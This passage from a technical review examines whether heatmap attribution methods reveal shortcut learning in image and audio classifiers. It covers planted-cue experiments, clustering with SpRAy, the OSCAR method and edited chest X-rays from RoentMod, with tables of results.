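Every dataset except Follicles, a medical collection used unchanged, had two versions with 1,000 pictures each. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the cue and 98% of the other class had the opposite value. In the asymmetric version, the cue was evenly split in one class and split 98% to 2% in the other. The smallest groups had ten pictures, eight for training and two for validation.

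The networks learned the shortcuts, but ordinary testing didn't reveal this. On the symmetric version of Squares, a network was 97.5% accurate on the validation images, but only 51.1% accurate when all four groups were weighted equally and 1.8% accurate on the worst group.

Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy with a variant of LRP to infer each picture's group. The table shows how many of the pictures assigned to each group belonged there, from the least accurate group to the most accurate.

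| Dataset | Task | Cue | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 82–100% | 98–100% |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark | 20–99% | No usable labels |
| Camelyon17 | Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | 73–99.6%, one class only | 65–99.8% |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
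| Follicles | Early or growing follicle | Size of the follicle | 63–97% (only one version) | |

Results were consistently good only for Squares, which has the simplest cue. The worst usable result was for the ten pictures that had a strong watermark and showed people who weren't smiling. SpRAy assigned 30 pictures to this group, and only six belonged there.

This was surprising, because SpRAy's original success was finding a copyright tag. But every face in this experiment had a watermark and only its opacity varied, so the pictures did not divide clearly into those with the cue and those without. Gender is harder still, because the network can infer it from a beard, makeup, hair or the shape of the chin, so the heatmaps may have little in common. Ten pictures may be too few to form a recognisable pattern when each looks different.

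Clustering can also pick up accidental patterns instead of small groups. On Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped some pictures by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these groupings as failures to find the intended cue, but they may have reflected real shortcuts that nobody had planned. An edit test could have settled this, but it was outside the scope of their study.

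The method took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They had to try many settings, especially different network layers to take the attributions from. Clear heatmaps did not always produce good clusters, and some of the best clusters came from heatmaps that looked poor. The researchers knew which cue they were looking for, and doubted that someone who didn't could get the same results.

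Still, the study is a harder test of labelling groups than of discovering shortcuts. In the smiling pictures, individual heatmaps clearly highlighted the watermark, so a reviewer could have noticed the shortcut without accurate group labels, which matter mainly for repair.

### Repairs with imperfect labels

Delzer and Bender tested four repair methods that need group labels, first with the true labels and then with SpRAy's. They also tested a fifth method that needs none. The table gives accuracy with all four groups weighted equally, averaged over the five dataset versions for which SpRAy produced usable labels.

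| Method | How it works | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high errors | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from the features, then retrains | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the cue's direction | 79.1% | 75.8% |
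| CFKD | Adds generated pictures that a teacher has labelled | 85.0% | Not needed |

SpRAy labels gave a lower score than true labels in 14 of the 20 comparisons behind these averages, but the repaired model was still better than the original in 19 of them, so even rough labels can be useful. The averages make SpRAy look better than it is, though, because they leave out the four dataset versions for which it produced no usable labels.

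Some individual results were much worse. With SpRAy labels instead of true labels, RR-ClArC's score on the smiling pictures fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. On Follicles it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the unrepaired network's 72.5%. For the smiling pictures, much of the drop came from choosing the wrong final model. The researchers trained many candidates and kept the one that did best on the validation pictures, but the smallest groups had only two validation pictures each, and SpRAy had mislabelled some pictures. Another candidate would have done about as well as the model chosen with true labels.

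CFKD doesn't depend on group labels, but it does need a teacher. It edits each picture until the network changes its answer, and the teacher then decides whether the correct answer has also changed. In this study, Delzer and Bender used a network trained on data without the shortcut as a stand-in for a human expert, who would have had to judge about 4,000 generated pictures for each dataset of 1,000.

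## Controlled experiments: visible shortcuts planted in images

Delzer and Bender could count SpRAy's mistakes because they knew the shortcut in each dataset. In planted-signal tests, researchers can check individual heatmaps in the same way because they put the shortcut into the training data themselves. They can also train a second model without the shortcut and compare the two models' heatmaps. This comparison can reveal false alarms, which case reports do not count.

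### Confirming that the model uses the cue

In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues confirmed each planted shortcut with a number they called the spurious score. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that the model assigned to some other class, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction changed to the cue's class:

Spurious score = P( f(x with cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the class the model predicts for picture x, and j is the class that had the cue in training. If a model puts 200 untagged X-rays in classes other than j, and adding a hospital tag moves 180 of them to j, its score is 0.90. A model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and cue in the study.

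The score comes from repeating an edit test over many pictures, which gives the experiment a firm basis. But the cut-offs exclude every model that scores between 0.1 and 0.85, and natural shortcuts may often be weak. The truck logo, for example, probably changed few of the CLIP-based classifier's answers. Results from models whose answers almost always follow the cue may overstate how well attribution methods detect a shortcut that weak.

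### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues planted a cue that filled most of the picture. They placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97% accurate on test pictures that showed only sky or only bamboo, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

The researchers made heatmaps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with a mask that put all the attribution on the background and none on the animal. They measured the match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look. In its usual form, software slides a small window over both images, calculates

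SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d))

for each position, and averages the results. Within a window, μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean values of the two images, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. The small constants c and d prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. A map of random noise scored about 0.000003 against the attribution maps in this experiment.

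Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the background mask. The other two, SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad, scored 0.06 and 0.08. Both are variants of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of a picture.

The scores were much higher, from 0.78 to 0.98, when the researchers relaxed the mask by weighting it with an attribution map of the same background without the animal. VarGrad now came first and SmoothGrad Squared second. This reversal suggests that the relaxed mask is an easy test. A high score against it mainly shows that a method treats the background much the same with or without the animal, not that the background receives most of the attribution. The scores against the plain mask are better evidence, and they support the more modest conclusion that most of the methods gave the background a substantial share of the attribution.

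All of these scores also come from the faulty network. A sound network's heatmaps might highlight some of the sky and bamboo too, and without that comparison the experiment can't show how well the heatmaps distinguish a faulty network from a sound one.

The same paper tested whether the maps reveal wrong training labels. A network trained with 10% of the labels flipped was 88% accurate on the test set, compared with 94% for one trained on correct labels. The researchers then compared maps of the same training picture from a network that had learned it with the right label and from one that had learned it with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods, so the maps gave little sign of which labels were wrong.

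### Four ways to compare the maps

The 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues added the missing comparison with sound models. Its three tasks were estimating a child's bone age (in five age groups) from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. The planted cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. For each condition, the researchers trained five models from different random starting points and averaged the results.

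They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and used SSIM to make four comparisons.

| Measure | First map | Second map | A useful method scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty model, picture with the cue | Mask showing only the cue | High |
| Cause for concern | Faulty model, clean picture | Sound model, same clean picture | Low |
| False alarm | Sound model, picture with the cue | Faulty model, same picture | Low |
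| False alarm against the mask | Sound model, picture with the cue | Mask showing only the cue | Low |

The cause-for-concern measure represents the case where the signal is unknown. A developer who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged X-rays to examine, so the faulty model's maps could raise suspicion only if they look different from a sound model's maps of the same X-rays.

To interpret the scores, the researchers treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

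### The hospital tag

In the bone-age task, the researchers added the tag "MGH" to the X-rays of children in the pre-puberty group.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

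For plain gradients, the known-signal score of 0.65 means the faulty model's map of a tagged X-ray looked moderately similar to a mask of the tag alone. The researchers count this as a success, and a person who knew about the tag would probably see it in the map. The faulty and sound models' maps had a weak similarity of 0.37 on untagged X-rays and a higher similarity of 0.51 on tagged ones.

The last row of the table gives reason to doubt the success in the first row. Gradient maps from the sound model, which did not rely on the tag, scored 0.56 for similarity to the tag mask, only 0.09 less than maps from the faulty model, which did. On the dog pictures, the sound model's maps scored higher than the faulty model's, at 0.76 and 0.71. Across all twelve combinations of task and method, the faulty model's maps were on average only 0.08 closer to the mask.

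Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution methods can identify a visible shortcut, such as a tag in the image, when the user already knows about it, but are also prone to false alarms. The false alarms make a detection less useful, because the tag might stand out almost as much in the attribution map of a model that ignored it. Removing the tag from the image and checking whether the prediction changes would show whether the model relies on it.

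Guided Backpropagation scored highest on all four measures, so it was the best at showing the tag and the worst on the other three, where lower is better. This fits the earlier finding that randomising a network's weights barely changes the method's maps. A method that outlines the tag for any model will match the tag mask well.

Adebayo and colleagues also cite separate support for the finding about false alarms. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021), Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar tested attribution methods on artificial tasks with a known correct explanation. The methods often highlighted irrelevant features, even in simple settings.

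### The blurred background

The methods did much worse when the cue was a blurred background. The known-signal score for gradients was 0.21 for bone age, 0.13 for knees and 0.29 for dogs, and no method scored above 0.35 on any task. The faulty models were certainly using the blur, because adding it changed most of their predictions. Even someone who suspected the blur would have found little evidence of it in the heatmaps.

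The blur may be harder to show because it changes texture without adding an object for a map to highlight. The size of the blurred area does not fully explain the difficulty, because the sky and bamboo also filled the background, and there the gradient maps scored 0.62 against a background mask.

The size of the drop is less certain, because the paper's appendix has another table that appears to make the same comparison for bone age but gives scores of 0.70 for gradients on the blur and 0.92 for Guided Backpropagation. The paper's conclusions rest on the low figures, and other work is consistent with them. Adebayo and colleagues write that *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) found attribution methods ineffective for cues that are hard to see. Zhou and colleagues also developed a way to control how much a model depends on a given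 feature, which let them measure the methods' effectiveness more precisely.

### What a similarity of 0.37 means

Adebayo and colleagues concluded from the cause-for-concern scores that the attribution methods do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe, but only Guided Backpropagation's scores, 0.64 to 0.75, clearly support this. A high score means that a method fails the test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored between 0.32 and 0.42 on the three tasks, and 0.37 counts as weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. For these methods, the faulty and sound models' maps of the same clean picture did differ.

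The tag may not have caused the difference, because two sound models that start from different random weights will also produce somewhat different maps. A similarity of 0.37 would be strong evidence that the shortcut had changed the maps if pairs of sound models scored 0.8, but no evidence if they also scored about 0.37. The researchers trained five models of each kind and could have compared the sound ones with each other, but the published scores don't include this comparison.

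They also argue that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than to warn about a real fault, because the false-alarm scores are usually higher than the cause-for-concern scores. This doesn't follow, because both maps in the false-alarm comparison come from a picture that contains the tag, and a tag with sharp edges can leave an outline in both, making them more alike. The similarity between the sound model's map and the tag mask is better evidence of false alarms.

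A stronger argument for the researchers' conclusion is that a developer usually has one model and no sound copy to compare it with. Even if the shortcut changes the map of an untagged hand, the developer would have to recognise the problem from that map alone. In the same paper's experiment with 200 people, those who hadn't been told about possible shortcuts did not reliably reject the faulty models.

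The cause-for-concern measure also covers only one way of encountering an unknown shortcut. Developers often test a model on data from the same source as the training data, which here would include the tag. Since every pre-puberty X-ray in the altered training set had one, a developer who opened a few heatmaps from that group would see it highlighted, even if no one had mentioned it, though a rarer tag would be easier to miss. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could find the tag this way but don't measure this separately from the known-signal case.

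### A computer that reads the heatmaps

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps contain information about a shortcut even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a second neural network that classified each heatmap as coming from a faulty or a sound model.

For each cue, the team trained 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones. They trained the reader on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the remaining 30 of each. The reader's accuracy on the test heatmaps is the explainer divergence score, where 50% is chance. Using many models improves on comparing one pair because the reader has to find a difference that holds across training runs.

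The experiments applied integrated gradients to two datasets of simple computer-generated images, dSprites (flat white shapes) and 3dshapes (coloured solids in a room). The planted cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image.

| Pictures | Cue | Accuracy on all heatmaps | Clean pictures from the cue's class | Clean pictures from other classes |
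|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 79.9% | 83.7% | 59.0% |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83.1% | 90.1% | 68.9% |
| dSprites | Noise | 71.7% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7% | 100% | 98.4% |

The last column is the most surprising because on 3dshapes the reader could almost always tell which kind of model had produced the map, even though these pictures have no cue and don't belong to the class that the cue accompanied. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in such maps that a person could use to tell the models apart. Their result supports the idea that the weak similarity of 0.37 could reflect a real effect of the shortcut, though the experiments used different pictures and models.

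This doesn't show that attribution can find unknown shortcuts in practice, because the reader had learned from thousands of labelled examples of one shortcut in one task. To use such a reader, a developer would first have to plant the suspected cue in many models. A developer who can do that can run an edit test on the original model with much less work. The experiment also did not test whether a reader trained on squares would detect a stripe.

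The reader may also have learned to detect some consistent difference between the two groups of models other than reliance on the cue, such as a side effect of training on altered pictures. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a spurious correlation can affect the features a model learns for unrelated classes. This might explain the last column, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

Their criticism of the earlier measures is more convincing. They invented an ideal method, whose maps highlight exactly what each model uses, and a useless one, whose maps are pure noise. The reader was 82.3% accurate with the ideal maps and 51.2% accurate with the noise. But the known-signal score was almost as high for the noise (0.965) as for the ideal maps (1.000). By the cause-for-concern score, the ideal maps for the faulty and sound models were nearly identical (0.991), even though on clean pictures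 from the cue's class the faulty model's maps highlighted the stripe's usual position and the sound model's maps highlighted the shape.

The SSIM formula may explain this. In a window where both maps are blank, every term except the constants is zero, so the result is exactly 1. Two mostly blank maps can therefore score close to 1 even if they highlight different things. The same can happen when a noisy map's values are so small that the constants dominate. Adebayo and colleagues found that pairs of random images scored below 0.00023, so the two teams must have scaled their maps or set up the measure differently. A score such as 0.65 is therefore hard to interpret without scores for a sound model and a noise map, measured the same way.

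### Looking for the cue in the training pictures

A heatmap of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag. One solution is to look for the tag in the training images the model learned it from. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) first find the training images that most influenced a prediction, then make a heatmap of each one.

The first step compares gradients. For each picture, the software calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the error L on that picture. Two pictures whose gradients point the same way pull the weights in the same direction during training, so learning one also helps with the other. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

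S(train, test) = cos( ∇L(test), ∇L(train) )

The second step takes the derivative of S with respect to each pixel of the training picture. A pixel gets a high value if changing it would strongly affect the picture's influence on the prediction.

The researchers trained a network to tell sheep from cows, using sheep pictures with a red square added in the bottom right corner. They left the test pictures unaltered, and the network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. On one such sheep, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the animal, which did not reveal the real problem. The most influential training pictures showed sheep with the square, and their maps highlighted the square.

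This demonstration is useful because it starts from a wrong prediction on an ordinary picture, which a developer would have. It is also an easy case, because a developer could have spotted a bright red square by opening a few of the sheep pictures in the training set. The method would be more valuable for a cue in a small share of a large dataset, where a developer is unlikely to find it by browsing.

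In a further experiment, Bacha and George varied the share of dog training pictures with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%, in 17 steps. The training set contained dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They then added the patch to ships in the test set. As the share rose, the network mistook more of the patched ships for dogs, and more of the strongest attribution in the most harmful training pictures fell inside the patch.

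The trend is what a working method should produce, but the evidence is thin. Each step used only five patched ships and the ten most harmful training pictures for each ship. The researchers also added the patch to the test pictures, so this part of the study tested a signal they already knew about. A developer who didn't know about the patch would have no patched ships to start from.

### Coughs in happy speech

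Researchers can plant a cue in a sound recording much as they plant a tag in an image, because the cue has a position in time. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) took recordings of emotional speech and added coughs only to those labelled "happy". They placed each cough at a random point, whereas most planted tags have a fixed position. The AUROC for recognising happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943 after they added the coughs, which is good evidence that the model had learned to use them.

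The method used to explain each prediction is similar to LIME and silences tenth-of-a-second segments of the recording. It fits a random forest (a set of decision trees) instead of LIME's linear model, so it can capture segments that matter in combination. The method ranked segments with a cough above segments without one 92% of the time.

For one recording, the researchers also showed the importance scores for a model trained on the original speech. The word "great" scored highest, but the cough had some importance too. They thought this was reasonable, because an unfamiliar noise may slightly affect the output of a model whose training data probably contained very few coughs. If so, the explanation was accurate, but a listener could still mistake it for evidence of a shortcut. With a random forest, the importance scores are relative, so they show which moments matter most within a recording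 but not how much the cough changes the prediction.

Bolaños and colleagues write that these explanations would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. That seems likely for a loud cough in every happy recording, since anyone who played the highlighted moment would hear it. But they did not test this with people, and the 92% figure for the faulty model is hard to interpret without the same figure for the clean one.

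### Weaker cues and more realistic pictures

Most of these experiments used a cue that appeared in every picture of a class. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead trained several networks on data with different amounts of watermarking. It divided the pictures into named parts, such as the eyes, and averaged each part's LRP scores over a watermarked test set. The watermark began to stand out clearly when about 15% of the training pictures had it. The eyes still ranked highly, so the networks apparently learned the real task as well as the shortcut.

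Averaging many maps, like clustering them, makes a weak cue easier to see. In this case, though, the watermark was already one of the named parts, and automatic segmentation software might not separate it out. When Adebayo and colleagues ran several such programs on their own planted cues, the programs isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

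Newer datasets allow finer control. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), each picture shows an item of clothing at a random position on a photographic background. The cue is a coloured patch, the background or a tint over the whole picture, and it matches the clothing with a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. With ten classes, a cue assigned at random would match 10% of the time. Researchers can use this design to find how strong the correlation must be before a heatmap starts to show the cue, and to compare the patch and background with the tint, which has no specific location.

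A pasted patch also looks unlike most natural artifacts. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) contains 105,500 synthetic images of 211 kinds of German traffic sign, with realistic dirt and wear and physically correct lighting. Researchers can change the lighting while keeping the rest of the scene fixed, so they could plant a cue that looks like part of the scene. The dataset doesn't itself show how well attribution methods would detect such a cue.

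### Checking explanations without a planted cue

Planting a cue takes a new model for each experiment, and the result may not apply to the model that a developer wants to check. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, avoid this by testing explanations on ordinary models. Their method measures how much a model relies on a concept that a user describes in words, such as "smiling". A separate image-and-text model finds 50 pictures that best match the description and locates the concept in each. The software then hides that area and measures how much the prediction changes:

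Attribution = average of M(x) − M(x̃)

Here M(x) is the probability the model gives a class for picture x, and x̃ is the same picture with the concept hidden. This automated edit test is similar to SPIRE but doesn't require people to outline every object first.

To check the results, the team calculated reference scores by blacking out each concept using a more precise outline. On photographs of faces, the method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.62 with the reference scores, depending on the model, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV, an older method that measures a model's sensitivity to concepts through its internal features. On everyday scenes, the correlation fell to 0.26 to 0.34 but was still higher than TCAV's.

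The comparison favours *Hide and Seek*, because both its scores and the reference scores come from hiding part of a picture. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a further experiment to address it. Even with this advantage, its scores agreed only modestly with the reference scores on everyday scenes.

The method found plausible shortcuts in ten image-captioning models. Ties were among the 20 objects that most strongly pushed captions towards male words in nine of the models, and cakes were among the top 20 for female words in seven. These results mostly confirm similar biases reported in earlier studies. The user has to supply the list of concepts, and the researchers note that the method can't test something like lighting, because there is no particular area to hide.

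## Cues without a location: texture, colour and image-wide statistics

A heatmap shows which part of an image a model relies on, but not which property of that part. When a map highlights a hospital tag in the corner of an image, a reader can guess the cue because the corner contains nothing else. When it highlights a cat, the model may be responding to the outline of the body, the texture of the fur, the colour or the sharpness of the focus. All four are in the same place, so models that use different cues can produce the same map. Other cues, such as a tint or a scanner's noise, cover the whole image. Adebayo and colleagues planted a blur that was close to an image-wide cue, and it hardly showed in their heatmaps.

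### Shape or texture

Concern about texture grew out of experiments that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. They used software to repaint one picture with the surface of another, giving a cat the skin of an elephant, for instance, and recorded which animal a network reported. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe the test in detail. It has 1,280 repainted pictures from 16 categories, and its score is

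Shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. People mostly go by shape. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture 70–80% of the time, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

Geirhos and colleagues could separate shape from texture because they edited pictures so that the two cues indicated different classes, as in a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A heatmap could not have separated them, because the outline and the skin are both on the animal.

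Researchers now dispute the result. Kim and colleagues found that even people had trouble recognising many of the repainted textures. The shape-bias score also depends heavily on which labels a network may choose from. With every label allowed, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet matched the shape in 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%, a shape bias of about 16%. With only a preselected set of labels, they matched the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%, a shape bias of 40%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that removing the texture from the background raised an ordinary network's score about as much as retraining it on repainted pictures did.

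In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in images and measured how much networks depended on each, rather than forcing a choice between cues. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, and modern training methods and newer designs, including vision transformers, substantially reduced that reliance. But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks favoured texture on a set of small images, while networks trained with language guidance shifted towards shape.

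A developer therefore can't assume that a current model uses one or the other. The main cue also varies by field. Burgert and colleagues found that models relied most on shape in everyday photographs, on colour in medical images and on texture in aerial and satellite images.

### A model that measures brightness

A small example shows how a correct map can mislead. Suppose a model's score is the average brightness of four pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the pixels are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.5. Each pixel's gradient is always one quarter, so integrated gradients give each pixel a quarter of its difference from the baseline.

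| Method | Each bright pixel | Each dark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from black | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients from white | −0.025 | −0.225 |
| Plain gradient | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a black baseline, the two bright pixels get 90% of the attribution, and the map is a faint copy of the picture. If those pixels belong to a white cat on a dark sofa, a reader will wrongly infer that the model recognises a cat. The attribution itself is accurate, since the bright pixels contribute 0.45 of the score of 0.5.

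With a white baseline, the dark pixels get 90% of the attribution instead, so the same model seems to rely on the sofa. The plain gradient correctly gives all pixels equal attribution, but a reader might see the even map and think the method failed.

Covering parts of the picture leads to the same mistake. Blacking out the cat lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.05, while blacking out the sofa lowers it only to 0.45. Shuffling the pixels is a better test. The score stays at 0.5, which shows that the layout doesn't matter, whereas a model that recognised cats would probably no longer find one. Dimming the whole picture by half lowers the score to 0.25, which shows that brightness matters, but a developer would try this only after thinking of brightness.

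### Race, diet and hospital stains

Chest X-rays contain a natural example of a cue with no clear location. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The networks achieved an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

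The researchers then looked for the source of the information. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave at most 0.65. They also altered the images.

| Change to the X-rays | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Removing bone-density information (score for Black patients) | 0.95–0.96 |
| Adding noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.64–0.72 |
| Covering the regions that heatmaps highlighted | 0.67 or more |

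In most cases, one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole image. Networks also did well on X-rays filtered until no anatomy was recognisable.

Covering the highlighted regions reduced the AUROC, so those regions probably contained useful information, although covering part of an image can also disrupt a network. But much of the information remained elsewhere in the image, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, where an average of 35.7 of 49 regions were enough to identify the hospital. A developer who cropped out the few bright regions would not have removed the cue.

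The researchers trained these networks to predict race. The networks' success shows that the information is available, but it doesn't show that a network trained to detect a disease uses it.

Knee X-rays contain similarly scattered information. In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from these images whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. They used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUROC as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The networks could also predict the year in which a clinic took the X-ray.

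Removing suspected cues, such as differences between clinics and scanner makes, helped little. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill says that a model blocked from learning one cue "will instead learn another it previously ignored". Some of the signal may come from real differences between people. If men drink more beer than women, for example, a network that can estimate sex from a knee X-ray will predict beer drinking better than chance.

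*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* points out that the bean predictions came with spurious saliency maps. A map that highlights the joint can look anatomically sensible even when the prediction has no medical basis. Hill and colleagues note that a network's ability to learn these cues doesn't mean it uses them when trained for another task.

In pathology, the spurious cue is often colour. Laboratories dye thin slices of tissue before scanning them, and the shade varies with the dyes and the scanner, so it can reveal which hospital a slide came from. Because the tint affects every pixel, a pathologist who sees a heatmap highlight the cells may conclude that the model relies on their structure when it actually relies on their shade.

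Burgert and colleagues found that medical models depend heavily on colour, which makes it plausible that they use a hospital's stain as a shortcut but doesn't show that they do. Networks did learn such a shortcut in Delzer and Bender's 2026 experiments, where clustering the heatmaps sorted the slides by hospital with only mixed success. A simpler test for someone who suspects the stain is to recolour one hospital's slides to match another's and see whether the predictions change.

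### Ranking regions across a dataset

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduced a method called OSCAR in December 2025, which combines the heatmaps of a whole dataset to look for cues that people can't see. It needs a labelled attribute that a model might be using as a shortcut, such as the patient's sex, and it compares three networks:

- the network under test
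- a network trained to predict the attribute
- a baseline trained for the original task on data in which the attribute says little or nothing about the label.

The software divides every image into the same regions, ranks the regions by average attribution and takes each region's median rank over the test set, giving one list of ranks per network. If the tested network uses sex as a shortcut, its list should resemble that of the network trained to predict sex.

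But both networks might give high ranks to the chest and low ranks to the empty corners for ordinary reasons. OSCAR therefore fits a straight line that predicts each list from the baseline's list, and correlates what is left over:

ρ = corr(eₜ, eₐ)

Here eₜ is the part of the tested network's ranks that the baseline can't explain, and eₐ is the same for the network that predicts the attribute.

The researchers created shortcuts by selecting the training images. They linked hair colour to gender in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs to sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease to sex in brain scans. In the face and X-ray data, the link held for 99.5% of the training images. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. When the researchers weakened the link, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces, as a useful measure of the shortcut should.

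The regions that contributed most were in the lower part of the face for face images, and spread across much of the image for X-rays. The researchers suggest that shadows from breast tissue may be part of the reason, but they acknowledge that the networks may not work this way. OSCAR can't be used to check, because it only ranks regions. If it were applied to the brightness model with a black baseline, it would show where the pictures are usually bright, and a reader would still have to guess that brightness was the cue.

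OSCAR also tests only a known signal, because someone must first label the suspected attribute. Anyone with those labels can compare accuracy between groups, which already exposed large gaps in the biased face and X-ray networks. OSCAR also needs roughly aligned images, so that each region covers the same part of the body.

OSCAR adds information about location, which was most useful when the cue had one. The researchers used the region scores to reduce the influence of suspicious regions at prediction time. On faces, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75% with one type of network and from 17% to 38% with another. On X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% with the first but fell from 35% to 33% with the second.

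### Adding a disease to an X-ray

An edit test can identify a property that has no clear location, as long as someone can change that property and little else. Image generators can now make such edits from a written request. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined a chest X-ray generator with an image editor, so that a user can request changes to a real X-ray, such as adding a mass in the right upper lung.

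In the first version of the study, which had no real images for comparison, two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic. For six diseases, the requested finding appeared in 89–99% of the images. The researchers dropped two other conditions that the software added less reliably. In the journal version, Cooke and colleagues (2026) mixed in real follow-up X-rays, and the radiologists judged 97% of 504 edited images realistic.

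The researchers then tested four existing models that each detect several diseases. They added one disease to X-rays with no abnormal findings and measured whether the predicted probabilities of the others rose. In all four models, added diseases changed predictions they should not have affected. Even in Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. For one of the other models, saliency maps highlighted the added disease instead of the area where the predicted one would normally appear. The maps were informative because the diseases had different locations.

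These results probably overstate the fault, because the edits changed more than the researchers requested. For most of the other diseases, 35–50% of the images edited to show the disease also showed an enlarged heart, so a model that reported an enlarged heart was often right. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the software may make changes that are invisible to people but that a model can detect.

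Retraining provided better evidence that the shortcuts were real. A model trained on both real and edited X-rays did better on new, real X-rays from the NIH than a similar model trained only on real ones. Its AUROC for fluid in the lungs was 0.901, compared with 0.766 for the other model. But it tended to underestimate one disease when another was present, apparently because each edited image had only one added disease.

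The main limit for finding unknown cues is that the user has to name the property to change. The study tested diseases, not scanner noise or image sharpness. The generative networks that DeGrave and colleagues used on COVID-19 X-rays did not need a named property and revealed a difference in brightness at the borders, but they changed several things at once.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also search a network's internal features for signs of a cue. Pedersen and colleagues attached probes to successive layers of a medical model. These probes may also indicate what kind of cue the model uses, because earlier experiments had linked noise across the whole image to early layers and localised marks to later ones.

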